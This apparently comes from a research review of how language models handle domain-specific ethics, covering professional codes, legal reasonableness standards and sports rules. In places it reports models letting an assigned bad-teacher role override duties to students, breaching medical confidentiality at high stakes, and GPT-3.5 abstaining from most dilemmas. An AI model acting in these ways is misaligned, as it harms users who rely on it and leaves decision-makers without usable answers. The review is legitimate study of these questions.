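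Naming the profession made almost no difference (89.1% with the name, 88.1% without), so these models rarely need a label to recognise the setting. The stakes mattered more. The average was 93.7% when they were high and 83.4% when they were low, and a few models changed drastically:

| Model | Duty | High stakes | Low stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | Honesty in medicine | 100.0% | 8.8% |
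| Command A | Honesty in medicine | 97.4% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Honesty in law | 100.0% | 19.7% |
| Command A | Confidentiality in medicine | 53.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Confidentiality in medicine | 30.0% | 92.5% |

When the stakes were high, Command A did better on medical honesty but worse on medical confidentiality. Both results came from its tendency to disclose more when the consequences looked more serious. Ten of the twelve models did worse on medical confidentiality at high stakes.

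In everyday life, it is sensible to mention what matters, leave out what doesn't, and break a confidence if enough depends on it. The models may be applying that standard where the code is stricter. This would be another case of a domain's rule failing to override a default, though the experiment did not test that explanation.

The largest gaps probably overstate how often this happens. There were 18 stories for twelve combinations of value and profession, so one badly handled story can produce a 90-point gap. In most combinations, the stakes made little difference. The grading can also create a gap. For protecting classified information and similar institutional secrets, the panel's scores were 88.2% at high stakes and 9.9% at low stakes, but GPT-5.6 Luna's own grades were 75.0% and 75.6%.

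### Codes that disagree

Professional codes don't always agree, though scoring a model against them assumes that they do. The Royal College of Physicians in London rejects "clinical autonomy" as a value for doctors, while other professions prize their independence. Codes can also conflict with the law. The American Nurses Association holds that protecting a confidence can be ethically justified even when a state requires a report. A nurse who follows this position may therefore break the law, and a model that advises her to report could be right under the law but wrong under the association's standard.

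Lawyers have two duties that are both called autonomy. A client decides the objectives of his case and can dismiss his lawyer at will, but an advocate must also resist pressure from her client. "Respect autonomy" is poor guidance when the client wants her to do something that would compromise her independence.

Rules also differ by place. The American Bar Association's Model Rules permit a lawyer to reveal confidential information to prevent a death, but New Jersey's version requires it if a crime would cause the death. Most of ContextAdapt's source documents come from Britain, the United States and international bodies, so a correct answer based on another country's rule could lose marks. A model often has to be told where the professional works before it can answer.

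### Recording the domain or assigning a role

Two projects from 2025 record a domain or assign a professional role without using a professional code as the standard. Aijaz, Batra and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Compass*, collected 13,576 morally ambiguous cases from 28 Reddit forums. A language model then extracted the features of each case, including its domain, the consequences, the intention and the principles that the act upheld or violated. The team scores an act with a weighted sum of ratings between −1 and 1:

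Score = w₁ × consequences + w₂ × principles + w₃ × intention

An act is right if its score is above a threshold, wrong if its score is below the negative of that threshold, and grey in between. Each of 17 domains has its own default threshold, which rises when the ratings for a case vary a lot. Domains with well-documented rules, such as bioethics, have a narrow grey area, and less regulated ones, such as the ethics of AI, have a wide one. The weights can also depend on the domain.

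The team demonstrates the method on the trolley problem, which they treat as medical ethics with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Letting five people die scores −0.59, which counts as wrong. Diverting the trolley so that it kills one person scores −0.23, which falls inside a grey area of about ±0.26.

This lets the domain affect the verdict, but only crudely. If a boxer's punch scores −0.5, a wider threshold could change the verdict from wrong to grey but never to right. To reach "right", someone would have to rate the punch as upholding a principle, such as keeping to the agreed rules, and they would already need to know the rules of boxing to do that. Settings for a whole domain also can't represent the conditions under which a doctor may disclose a secret. Eight ethicists checked the language model's work on 32 cases and mostly agreed with it, but Aijaz and colleagues did not compare any model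 with a professional code.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *EMNLP*), a different team from Delphi's, asked 14 models to play a teacher and respond to 88 dilemmas in English and Chinese. The dilemmas included conflicts between loyalty to colleagues and school norms, and between parents' wishes and educational standards. Nine experts then classified the reasoning in each answer by psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development. They gave a score of 1 to reasons about punishment or self-interest, 2 to reasons about approval, law or order, and 3 to reasons about fairness or universal principles.

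Sound professional conduct can lose marks on this scale. A teacher who refuses to discuss a pupil's records because the school's rules forbid it scores 2, while one who overrides the rules on principle scores 3, even if the rules exist to protect the pupil. Like the early research on athletes' "game reasoning", the study measures how mature the reasons are, not whether the decision was correct. It compares models with human teachers only on personality questionnaires, so there are no human scores for the dilemmas.

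The models' average scores ranged from 1.97 to 2.81 in English and from 2.48 to 2.93 in Chinese. Five models scored about 2.0 in English and at least 2.84 in Chinese, while the other nine models' scores differed by no more than 0.13 between the two languages. Jiang and colleagues attribute such differences to cultural norms in the training data. However, nearly every English answer from those five models scored exactly 2, so the cause may be how the models answered in English or how the experts rated those answers. Jiang and colleagues also report that models designed for reasoning scored significantly higher than the others in English (p = .018), but a rank test on the 14 overall scores they published gives a p-value of about 0.3.

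In another experiment, closer to wrongful permission, they told the models to play a teacher with a fault, such as laziness or offensiveness, and then gave them messages from students. The share of harmful answers ranged from 13% for Baichuan2-7B to 92% for DeepSeek-R1. Switching on the reasoning mode of Qwen3-235B raised its share from 68% to 89%. This partly measures obedience, since the prompt asked for a bad teacher. But a real teacher still has duties to students when someone asks her to be lazy, and most of these models let the assigned role override those duties.

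### Reasonable conduct in law

The law often uses standards instead of fixed rules. A speed limit is a rule, but a shop's duty to clean up a spill within a reasonable time is a standard, because someone has to decide what is reasonable. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 26 models and 500 people 25 questions of this kind. About half the people estimated the reasonable amount and the rest gave the ideal amount. Each model estimated the reasonable amount 20 times per question.

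The models' answers generally fell within the range of the human ones. The two sets of answers differed significantly on 23 of the 25 questions, but the separation was very large on only four. These are some of the questions on which the medians differed:

| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| How long may the government detain an immigrant before removal? | 10 days | 90 days |
| How long may someone wait for a criminal trial? | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
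| How long may an employer bar a former employee from working for competitors? | 6 months | 12 months |
| What share of its profits should a car maker spend on extra safety features? | 15% | 5% |
| How likely is a company liable for pollution to pollute again? | 50% | 30% |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the models are more favourable to governments and companies than people are. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that the models gave these institutions more leeway than they gave to people, but the study compared the models' answers with human answers to the same questions. It did not compare how the models treated institutions with how they treated individuals.

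Some of the difference may come from the models' knowledge of the law. American immigration law gives the government 90 days to remove someone after a final order, which matches the models' median answer. Nearly all the models answered that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering, the period set by law in some American states. Legal knowledge would not explain the answer about car safety, so the models may still favour companies.

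The models' answers also varied much less than people's, with the models sometimes applying a standard as if it were a fixed rule. Their answers were somewhat closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. These differences were small but in the same direction for every model family. A court that replaced a jury with such a model would lose much of the jury's disagreement and slightly favour some groups' views.

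Matching public opinion is a sensible aim for a model when the law relies on ordinary judgement. In negligence cases, juries often decide whether someone took reasonable care, and the standard is supposed to reflect what people can expect of one another. Courts also consider how ordinary viewers would understand a television advertisement when deciding whether it makes a serious offer. A model that predicted lay opinion well could help a lawyer or a regulator with such questions.

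Common opinion doesn't always settle what the law counts as reasonable. The American judge Learned Hand held in 1932 that tugboat owners should have carried radios to receive storm warnings, although most tugs did not. In most cases, he wrote, reasonable prudence is common prudence, but "strictly it is never its measure". Kevin Tobia's surveys suggest that people think about reasonableness in a similar way. In 13 scenarios, their estimates of a reasonable amount fell between their estimates of the average and ideal amounts.

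For other standards, lay opinion is the wrong target. American antitrust law prohibits "unreasonable" restraints of trade, and whether an agreement between companies is unreasonable depends on how it affects competition. Few people could estimate that effect, so a model that matched public opinion would be reproducing guesses. Lay opinion may also be the wrong target for limits on police powers, because these limits exist partly to protect suspects whom the majority might be happy to see detained for longer.

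*The Generative Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) found that models can reproduce lay reasoning even where it departs from legal doctrine. Arbel repeated three published experiments, treating each new session with a model as a separate participant so that the model could not make its answers consistent across conditions. When judging negligence, the models, like people, gave more weight to what others normally do than to the costs and benefits of a precaution, whereas legal textbooks give more weight to costs and benefits. The models also judged hidden fees in a contract to be more enforceable than fair, as ordinary consumers do.

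Such a model might predict a jury's verdict well and still give a law student the wrong answer about doctrine. Arbel therefore proposes using models as a reference for what ordinary people think, much as a judge consults a dictionary, and not to make the final decision. He adds that models are better at identifying which factors matter to people than at estimating how much each matters.

### Whether professional or general ethics should prevail

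Even when a model correctly identifies a professional duty, that duty can conflict with ordinary morality. Asscher and Musolesi (2026), in *The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI*, point out that a general-purpose model can't avoid this problem, because the same system translates, gives medical advice and chats, and so brings some form of general ethics to every professional task. They distinguish several answers to the problem in the earlier literature on professions.

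The translation scholar Andrew Chesterman argued that professional ethics must give way to general ethics, because a profession concerns only part of society while general principles concern everyone. Taken strictly, this would require a lawyer to reveal a client's confession whenever ordinary morality favoured it, and clients would soon stop confessing. Chesterman's defenders could reply that general ethics itself supports the lawyer's silence, because fair trials depend on it. That reply comes close to another view, that professional duties derive from ordinary moral concerns and never really compete with them.

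The opposite answer is that professional ethics prevails, because a doctor's duties, for instance, come from the purpose of medicine. This protects patients and clients from a professional's private moral views, but it also means that professionals must follow even a bad code. The slave-catcher objection to relying on roles alone applies here too.

Asscher and Musolesi suggest that models can reach a compromise between these positions. They describe this with John Rawls's term "reflective equilibrium", the process of adjusting principles and judgements to each other until they fit. In practice, the compromise appears as a threshold. Researchers could look for it by giving a model acting as a legal adviser a series of similar cases in which the threat to other people gradually increases, and recording when it starts to recommend breaking a confidence.

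Professional codes already include exceptions for serious harm, which set the point at which concern for others outweighs loyalty to a client. A model therefore often only has to apply the right exception. ContextAdapt's results on medical confidentiality suggest that some models don't. Gemma 3 27B often recommended disclosure in high-stakes cases that didn't meet the codes' exception, so its threshold seems to be lower than the profession's.

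Asscher and Musolesi also describe how further training could move a threshold, using a reward with two parts:

Total reward = α × agreement with the desired professional ethics − β × departure from the model's existing behaviour

A larger α moves the model further towards the chosen threshold, and a larger β keeps more of its old behaviour. The evaluator has to choose the threshold because the formula can't determine it. Asscher and Musolesi accept that this choice is partly subjective, but they don't conclude that every choice is equally good.

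A chatbot may not have the professional's duties at all. ContextAdapt told each model that it was the doctor or solicitor in the story, but someone who confides in an ordinary chatbot doesn't usually get the legal protection that covers a conversation with a lawyer. A model that promised a lawyer's confidentiality could therefore mislead its user even if it had applied the lawyers' code perfectly.

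## Ways to extend a model to a new domain

A developer who wants a model to judge boxing or legal advice correctly has to supply knowledge of that domain, which can be principles, labelled cases, the text of the rules or the reasons behind them.

| Method | What goes in | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Build a system for one domain | The domain's principles and experts' verdicts on some cases | Derives rules that fit the verdicts and applies them to new cases |
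| Train on labelled cases | Descriptions of acts in the domain, each with a verdict | Adjusts a general model until its outputs match the verdicts |
| Supply the rules | Rule text, in the prompt or retrieved from a collection | Reads the rules together with the case |
| Combine learned judgements with stated rules | A model of everyday judgement and a list of rules | Reconciles the model's verdicts with those of the rules |
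| Reason from a rule's purpose | A rule and, if possible, the reason for it | Works out whether the act defeats the purpose and what else is at stake |

### A system for one domain

Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and a colleague developed MedEthEx in 2006 to give advice only on medical dilemmas. According to Nallur's *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), the team started from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard work in the field. The program derived the detailed rules from training cases, and the team aimed for rules that trained medical ethicists would accept.

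Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that could save his life. The program MedEthEx treats the refusal as less than fully autonomous, because he may not foresee the consequences, so it gives his autonomy less weight and advises the nurse to try again to change his mind. The nurse is free to ignore the advice. MedEthEx was a proof of concept, and the team never tested it with people at work.

The Andersons later built GenEth, which extends the approach beyond medicine. An ethicist enters cases from a domain with the right action for each, and the program searches for a principle that gives the right action in all of them.

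An expert can read the rules that such a program derives and object to them, which she can't do with the numbers inside Delphi. But someone has to describe every case in terms the program uses. If those terms include harm and benefit but not consent, the program can't learn that consent makes a punch in the ring acceptable, however many boxing cases it is given.

Other systems for a single domain start from existing rules. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed in 2008 that military robots check every planned action against the laws of war, which permit killing in some circumstances and forbid it in others. If a constraint is precise, designers can be mathematically certain that the robot will never break it. But the laws of war also forbid harm out of proportion to the military goal, and Nallur doubts that any known system could determine what is proportionate.

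Nallur thinks ethics for particular domains might be a step towards machines that behave ethically in general, since people expect different conduct from a car and a nursing robot. He acknowledges that this is speculation, and these systems give one reason to doubt it. A program that has learned when to respect a patient's refusal has learned nothing about how lawyers should act, so its developers would have to start again for each profession.

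### Training on cases from the domain

Delphi learned everyday morality from labelled examples, and a developer could continue its training with examples from boxing or law. Some results suggest that a few examples might be enough. With 0.1% of the Norm Bank's training examples, or fewer than 2,000, the model reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 93.2% for the full set. Jiang and colleagues also trained Delphi on 100 examples for each part of ETHICS, and its accuracy was between 2.5% and 100.9% higher than that of its predecessors, T5-11B and UNICORN. These gains are relative, so the largest means that accuracy doubled, which is easier from a low starting point.

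However, all these examples describe everyday life, which Delphi had already learned well. A hundred counterexamples may achieve less in boxing, where punching an opponent is acceptable, because the model has learned from a great many cases that punching people is wrong.

A developer can also collect the cases that a model gets wrong and train it on corrected answers. Jiang and colleagues did this for social bias, taking 78,131 questions from Delphi's public demo, many of them about gender, race or religion. At least three people checked the answer to each question and corrected it if necessary. They then trained a new version, Delphi+, on these corrections as well as the Norm Bank, which reduced its rate of failing to affirm people's human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. The same procedure would work for sport if the people correcting the answers knew the rules.

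A training set for boxing, like a test set, needs examples of bites, low blows and punches after the bell as well as legal punches. It also needs everyday cases, or the model may become more lenient about street fights. When a league changes a rule, as the NBA did in 2016, every example that depends on the old rule becomes mislabeled.

### Learning which contexts matter

A labelled case gives a verdict without identifying which details changed it. Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, built a system called COMETH to identify those details from people's judgements. They wrote 300 scenarios, 50 for each of six acts, such as stealing, lying out of self-interest and killing to protect someone. They asked 101 people, mostly from Spain and France, whether they blamed or supported the person who acted, or were neutral. Each participant judged 50 scenarios, so about 17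 people judged each one.

For each act, COMETH groups the scenarios that people judged alike. It compares the spread of answers to a new scenario, S, with the average spread in each existing group, C, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(S, C) = Σ P(r | S) × log [P(r | S) / P(r | C)], summed over the three responses r

A scenario joins the group whose average responses diverge least from its own, if that divergence is below 0.12. Otherwise it starts a new group. Groups that become nearly identical merge. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night. The responses were 18% blame, 24% neutral and 59% support. The nearest group averages 8%, 33% and 59%, a divergence of about 0.06, so the scenario joins that group.

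A language model then lists features that the scenarios in a group have in common, and COMETH learns how strongly each feature indicates each group. For a scenario that nobody has judged, COMETH predicts the group from the scenario's features and outputs that group's most common response.

COMETH matched the majority's response about 60% of the time, while the same language models matched it about 30% of the time when asked directly. That is a weak baseline, because guessing among three responses would score about 33%. The direct scores also varied widely with the prompt, from 41% to 64% for one Llama model. The feature lists can also be unreliable. The published list for the farmer scenario includes "armed attacker", but the printed scenario mentions only a stranger walking. Morlat and colleagues attribute much of the variation in COMETH's results to poor features.

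COMETH's approach is attractive for rule-governed domains because nobody has to tell the system in advance that "during a match" is an important detail. But COMETH groups scenarios by people's verdicts, not by the reasons for them. If people accept both a punch in a boxing match and a punch in self-defence, the two could end up in the same group. The reasons still matter when the details change. For example, hitting below the belt is acceptable in self-defence but against the rules in boxing.

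### Putting the rules in the prompt

It takes much less work to give a general-purpose model the rules and ask it to apply them. When a rule changes, the developer only has to replace the text. In RefereeBench, giving one model passages retrieved from the rulebooks slightly lowered its score, but that model also had to interpret video.

Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested whether established legal doctrine constrains a model as it constrains a human judge. They report that retrieving the doctrine brought seven models' outcomes and reasons closer to those of the European Court of Human Rights.

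In an earlier study, *Human Realignment*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kim (2025) got less encouraging results with broad moral principles. They gave three OpenAI models 41 dilemmas, mostly versions of the trolley problem, in which intervening sacrifices some lives to save more. Without further instruction, the models intervened in 64% of their answers, compared with 52% for people. Part of the human figure comes from a playful website of absurd trolley problems, so it is a rough guide at best.

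The team then added one of three instructions. The first described human dignity as absolute and ruled out any weighing of lives. The second allowed the model to balance dignity against the number of lives, and the third told it to save as many lives as possible. The table shows how often two of the models intervened.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| Dignity is absolute | 70.2% | 13.4% |
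| Balance dignity against lives saved | 88.9% | 72.6% |
| Save as many lives as possible | 87.1% | 81.8% |

GPT-4 barely responded to the instruction about absolute dignity. In a dilemma where a surgeon can save five patients by killing a healthy person for her organs, GPT-4 chose to do so almost every time, whatever the instruction. The wording may have encouraged this. The team added a closing line to fit dilemmas that weren't about trolleys into the same format, and their example of that line mentions the five patients saved but not the person killed.

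The newer o3-mini, which reasons before answering, followed the absolute rule closely. Its answers hardly changed when it was told to balance, which Engel and colleagues interpret as a failure to follow that instruction. Such a failure is harder to establish, because there is no agreed rate at which a model that balanced properly would intervene. The third model, GPT-3.5, declined to choose in 69% of its answers under the absolute rule and 80% under the balancing instruction, but only 5% when told to save the most lives.

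These models are now old. Roth (2026), in *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs*, quotes the summary of the study's 2026 journal version, which adds four models from other developers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to people's answers, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite responded most to the instructions. Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Nemo still strongly preferred saving the larger number, regardless of the instruction. The conclusion is still that explicit instructions only partly align models.

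A rulebook is easier to follow than a principle about dignity. "A player may tackle the opponent who has the ball" specifies the act, the person and the condition, so the dignity experiment probably exaggerates how often a model would ignore a rule of rugby. But the experiment does show that a model may keep to its default even when the prompt contains the right standard. Overriding that default is one of the four steps to a correct verdict. Engel and colleagues did not try worked examples or step-by-step reasoning, either of which might have helped.

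### Combining learned judgements with stated rules

If a model's default behavior can override a rule in the prompt, a developer can enforce the rule outside the model. Jiang and colleagues built such a system, DelphiHYBRID, to correct errors like approving genocide "if it creates jobs".

One example is shooting a bear to save your child. The system first uses GPT-3 to write paraphrases, such as "defending your child by shooting a bear", and splits the description into "shooting a bear" and "save your child". Delphi judges each version and each part. The system gets a second set of judgements from ten general rules that the philosopher Bernard Gert proposed as a common morality, including "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". To apply these rules, it uses another model to infer facts the description leaves out, such as what the person wanted and how others would see them.

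The system now has judgements (good, neutral or bad), some of which conflict. It links every conflicting pair and solves a maximum satisfiability problem, which roughly means finding the verdicts that satisfy as many of the logical constraints as possible and rejecting the judgements that don't fit. For "mass genocide for greater good", Delphi's positive judgement of "achieve a greater good" conflicts with its negative judgement of "mass genocide" and with the rule against killing, and the final verdict is negative.

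DelphiHYBRID was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on difficult questions from the public demo and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. The gain is modest, but a developer can also see which judgement or rule produced a verdict and correct it directly.

However, Gert's rules are general, so this version is a poor fit for boxing. A rule against causing pain would add to the objections to a legal punch, so DelphiHYBRID's verdict against boxers might well be firmer than Delphi's. Developers would have to add the rules of boxing and give them priority over Gert's. Otherwise, several everyday objections could outweigh a domain's permission.

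### Reasoning from a rule's purpose

Giving priority to the domain's rule creates the opposite problem, because sometimes the rule should give way. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models can recognize such cases. Their dataset, MoralExceptQA, has 148 short cases about three rules. The rule against jumping a queue is a convention of particular cultures, while the rule against interfering with other people's property is shared by many. The third rule is a new one, a summer camp's ban on "cannonballing", or jumping into the pool curled up in a ball.

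The cases come from experiments with 912 people in the United States. The experimenters varied who would gain from breaking the rule, who would suffer and whether the act would defeat the rule's purpose. The correct label for each case is the majority's answer.

| Rule | Case | People who would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| No jumping the queue | A traveller whose flight leaves in three hours | 5% |
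| No jumping the queue | A diabetic customer who urgently needs sugar | 88% |
| No interfering with property | Hank breaks all his neighbour's windows for $100 | 3% |
| No interfering with property | Hank paints over a mural by his neighbour's daughter because a stranger will otherwise kill his son | 87% |
| No cannonballing, because splashes ruin the art by the pool | A small child whose jump is quiet but makes a big splash | 32% |
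| No cannonballing, because the noise distracts children in the art tent | A child who has to escape from a bee | 70% |

The pool cases show why a rule's purpose matters. The small child's quiet jump would still ruin the art, and most people would not allow it. If the camp had banned cannonballs because of the noise, her jump would have done no harm. In another case, there is no art class that day, so there is nothing for the ban to protect. In the bee case, a noisy jump does defeat the purpose of the noise ban, but the child has a more urgent reason to get into the water.

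Jin and colleagues turned this reasoning into MoralCoT, a prompting method for OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT. The model answers a series of questions about the purpose of the rule, whether the act is compatible with that purpose, and who would gain or lose if someone broke the rule. Each answer becomes part of the next prompt. The last question is whether it is OK to break the rule in this case, taking all this into account.

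Accuracy alone would be misleading, since a model that never allows an exception gets 60.8% of the cases right. The team relied mainly on the F1 score, which they calculated separately for "yes" and "no" and then averaged, weighting each by how common that answer was. The F1 score for an answer combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how many of the cases calling for that answer it gets right.

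| System | Accuracy, all cases | F1, all cases | F1, queue | F1, property | F1, pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never allow an exception | 60.8 | 46.0 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 33.3 |
| Random answers | 48.8 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 57.6 | 48.4 |
| Delphi | 61.3 | 48.5 | 33.3 | 70.6 | 44.3 |
| GPT-3 | 59.0 | 52.3 | 36.5 | 72.6 | 41.2 |
| InstructGPT, asked directly | 64.4 | 53.9 | 42.4 | 70.0 | 50.5 |
| InstructGPT with MoralCoT | 66.1 | 64.5 | 62.1 | 70.7 | 54.0 |

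MoralCoT raised the overall F1 score by 10.5 points, almost entirely because of gains on the queue cases, but overall accuracy rose by less than two points. On the pool rule, which most resembles an unfamiliar domain, it scored only about six points more than random answers, and there were just 28 cases. The clearest change was that refusals to allow an exception fell from 98.5% of InstructGPT's errors when it was asked directly to 67.0% with MoralCoT.

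The abstract instead gives a lead of 6.2 points over an extended version of Delphi, whose overall F1 score it lists as 58.3. The 58.3 appears to be a mistake, because the accuracy and separate scores that Jin and colleagues report for this model are consistent only if the model allowed two exceptions in the whole dataset, which would make its overall F1 score about 49.

Their analysis of the errors raises a more basic doubt about whether the model reasoned from the rule's purpose at all. When the team tested InstructGPT on the separate questions, it did worst on the one about purpose, with an F1 score of 36.6, below the 41.5 for random answers. The extra questions may have helped mainly by drawing attention to the details of the case. Without them, 79% of InstructGPT's explanations quoted the rule without addressing the new circumstances, and it banned cannonballs even when there was no art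 class to disturb.

Those scores are four years old, and current models would probably do much better. In ContextAdapt, for instance, models rarely missed an exception that applied. But professional codes spell out their exceptions, unlike the camp's rule.

Legal cases with a harsh rule and a sympathetic defendant are more like the pool case. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people, lawyers and judges on cases in which following a rule conflicts with doing justice. Their six experiments produced about 50,000 decisions. Language models still seem considerably more rigid than people in legal decisions that call for discretion. Requiring reasons or supplying precedents makes little difference, though some prompts make the models slightly more flexible. Newer models may therefore still be too strict,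 as InstructGPT was.

Reasoning from purpose also has limits in sport, because many rules are meant to apply even when breaking them wouldn't affect their purpose. A tennis player whose shot lands a millimetre out loses the point, although a millimetre is almost no evidence of who is the better player. Players still need to know in advance that the umpire will apply the rule, so a model that waived it whenever its purpose seemed unaffected would make bad line calls. Some rules do require a judgement about purpose. Under football's advantage rule, for example, a referee lets play continue after a foul if stopping would help the offender.

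### The interpretation problem

Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, argue that adding rules about when to apply other rules can't remove the need for interpretation. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's claim that no rule contains the criteria for its own application. Any instruction can be read in more than one way, and a second rule that specifies the right reading also needs interpreting, as does a third.

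Badea and Artus's best example is the "flying wedge" in American football. Players linked arms in a V in front of the ball carrier and charged down the field. No rule banned this, and nobody could have deduced from the rules that someone would try it. It worked very well, but it was dangerous and turned a game of skill into one of brute strength, so the authorities banned it. Badea and Artus point out that the rules had never mentioned skill or flair. People judged the tactic by values outside the rules, and some may have realised how much they cared about those values only when the wedge threatened them.

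A model that relied on the rulebook alone would have classified the wedge as acceptable. One that also had a statement of the game's purpose, such as "reward skill", might have flagged it, but that statement needs interpreting too, since forming a wedge arguably takes skill.

Referees from different countries agree about most handballs, even though every rule is open to odd readings in principle, so the argument proves less than it may seem to. Wittgenstein himself thought that people show their grasp of a rule in how they go on applying it, usually without interpreting it first. They learn this through training and practice. That is a reason to give a model decided cases as well as rule text, and Badea and Artus likewise favour showing a machine what to do over telling it. Examples have the same weakness as rules in new situations, though, since any set of past cases is compatible with more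 than one way of deciding a new one.

### An invented sport

Models have read a great deal about football and boxing, so an invented sport is a better test of whether a method can cope with an unfamiliar domain. Suppose two teams play a game called bellrun, which has four rules:

1. A team scores by carrying the bell over the other team's line.
2. A player may push the opponent who is holding the bell, with open hands, between the shoulders and the waist.
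3. The player holding the bell may not speak, so that she cannot direct her team-mates.
4. Play stops when the referee blows the whistle.

Five incidents cover most of the difficulties.

| Incident | Sensible verdict |
|---|---|
| Mia pushes Noor, who is holding the bell, in the chest with open hands | Acceptable |
| Noor, holding the bell, shouts "Left!" to a team-mate | Wrong |
| Noor, holding the bell, shouts "Stop!" because a child has run on to the pitch | Acceptable |
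| After the whistle, Mia pushes Noor, who is still holding the bell | Wrong |
| Noor's team-mates link arms around her and march her over the line | Unsettled |

The likely results below follow from how each method works. Nobody has run the experiment.

**Training on labelled cases.** A model trained on 200 incidents from ordinary matches should get the first push and the shout of "Left!" right. If every example of a bell-carrier speaking is labelled "wrong", the model will probably condemn the warning about the child as well. It will judge the late push correctly only if the examples include incidents after the whistle. It can judge the linked arms only by their resemblance to other incidents.

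**Rules in the prompt.** The four rules settle the first, second and fourth incidents, but the model must combine two rules to settle the fourth, because rule 2 doesn't mention the whistle. The model may still condemn the first push if its everyday judgment overrides the rules. Read literally, rule 3 forbids the warning. No rule forbids the linked arms, so a model that relies on the text will accept them.

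When a system combines learned judgements with stated rules, its output depends on how much weight each consideration has. Suppose the everyday model's objection to pushing has a weight of 2, a general rule against hurting people also has a weight of 2, and bellrun's permission has a weight of 3. The objections total 4, so the system classifies Mia's legal push as wrong. Raising the permission's weight to 5 corrects that error, but the system will then classify the late push as acceptable unless it also represents rule 4. A better design gives the permission priority during play and no weight afterwards. The ban on speaking needs an exception for emergencies, which someone has to think of in advance.

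**Reasoning from purpose** is the only one of the four methods designed to handle the warning. Shouting "Stop!" doesn't direct Noor's team-mates, and a child could be injured if she stays silent. The method should also classify the late push as wrong, since the contest for the bell is over by then. It gives the wrong answer in a case that the table leaves out. If Noor shouts "Left!" when none of her team-mates can hear, she doesn't undermine the purpose of rule 3, but her opponents could fairly expect the referee to penalise her.

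None of the four methods works for the linked-arms tactic, because the rulebook doesn't give a purpose for the game as a whole. The tactic spoils bellrun if the game exists to test dodging, but it may be the best play anyone has found if the game exists to test teamwork.

### When to apply the rule, fall back or ask

A system can reasonably apply the domain's rule when the activity is clearly under way, the rule plainly covers the act, and the people affected have accepted the risk or have the protection the profession's code is meant to give them. Mia's first push meets these conditions, but her second doesn't because play has stopped, so the everyday verdict applies again. The system should also apply general morality when the rule would require serious harm that its purpose doesn't justify, as it would if it required Noor to keep silent about the child.

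A person needs to decide the case of the linked arms. The system also needs a person when a description omits an essential fact, such as whether the whistle had blown, but then it only has to ask the user for that fact.

Asking has costs, and a system that asks about everything is useless. A simple rule is to ask when the expected cost of a mistake exceeds the cost of asking:

Ask if p × L > c

Here p is the probability that the system's verdict is wrong, L is the loss if it is, and c is the loss from consulting someone. If L is 50 times c, the system should consult someone whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2%.

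The difficulty is estimating p. MoralCoT improved InstructGPT's yes-or-no answers, but it made the underlying probabilities fit people's responses less well, raising the cross-entropy (a measure of error for probabilities) from 1.59 to 3.20. A developer could instead run several methods and ask a person when the methods disagree. For bellrun, this would flag the warning about the child, which a literal reading of the rules forbids and reasoning from purpose allows. It could miss the linked arms if every method accepted them.

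The effect of abstaining also depends on the model's role. Engel and colleagues note that when a model only advises a judge, the judge at least learns from its refusal to answer that the case is hard. But GPT-3.5 abstained so often that a judge would have learned little from its refusals, and if it had been deciding the cases itself, most would have gone undecided. Morlat and colleagues propose a more selective approach for future versions of COMETH, which would consult people where its uncertainty or their disagreement is greatest and could then learn from their answers.

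The loss, L, depends on what the system can do. Badea and Artus argue that the risk from a misread rule grows with a machine's power to affect the world, which they call the Law of Interpretative Exposure. A program that comments on a bellrun match can risk guessing about the linked arms. One that awards the points should stop and ask the referee. If nobody is available, it should at least choose a reversible decision, such as recording the score as provisional.
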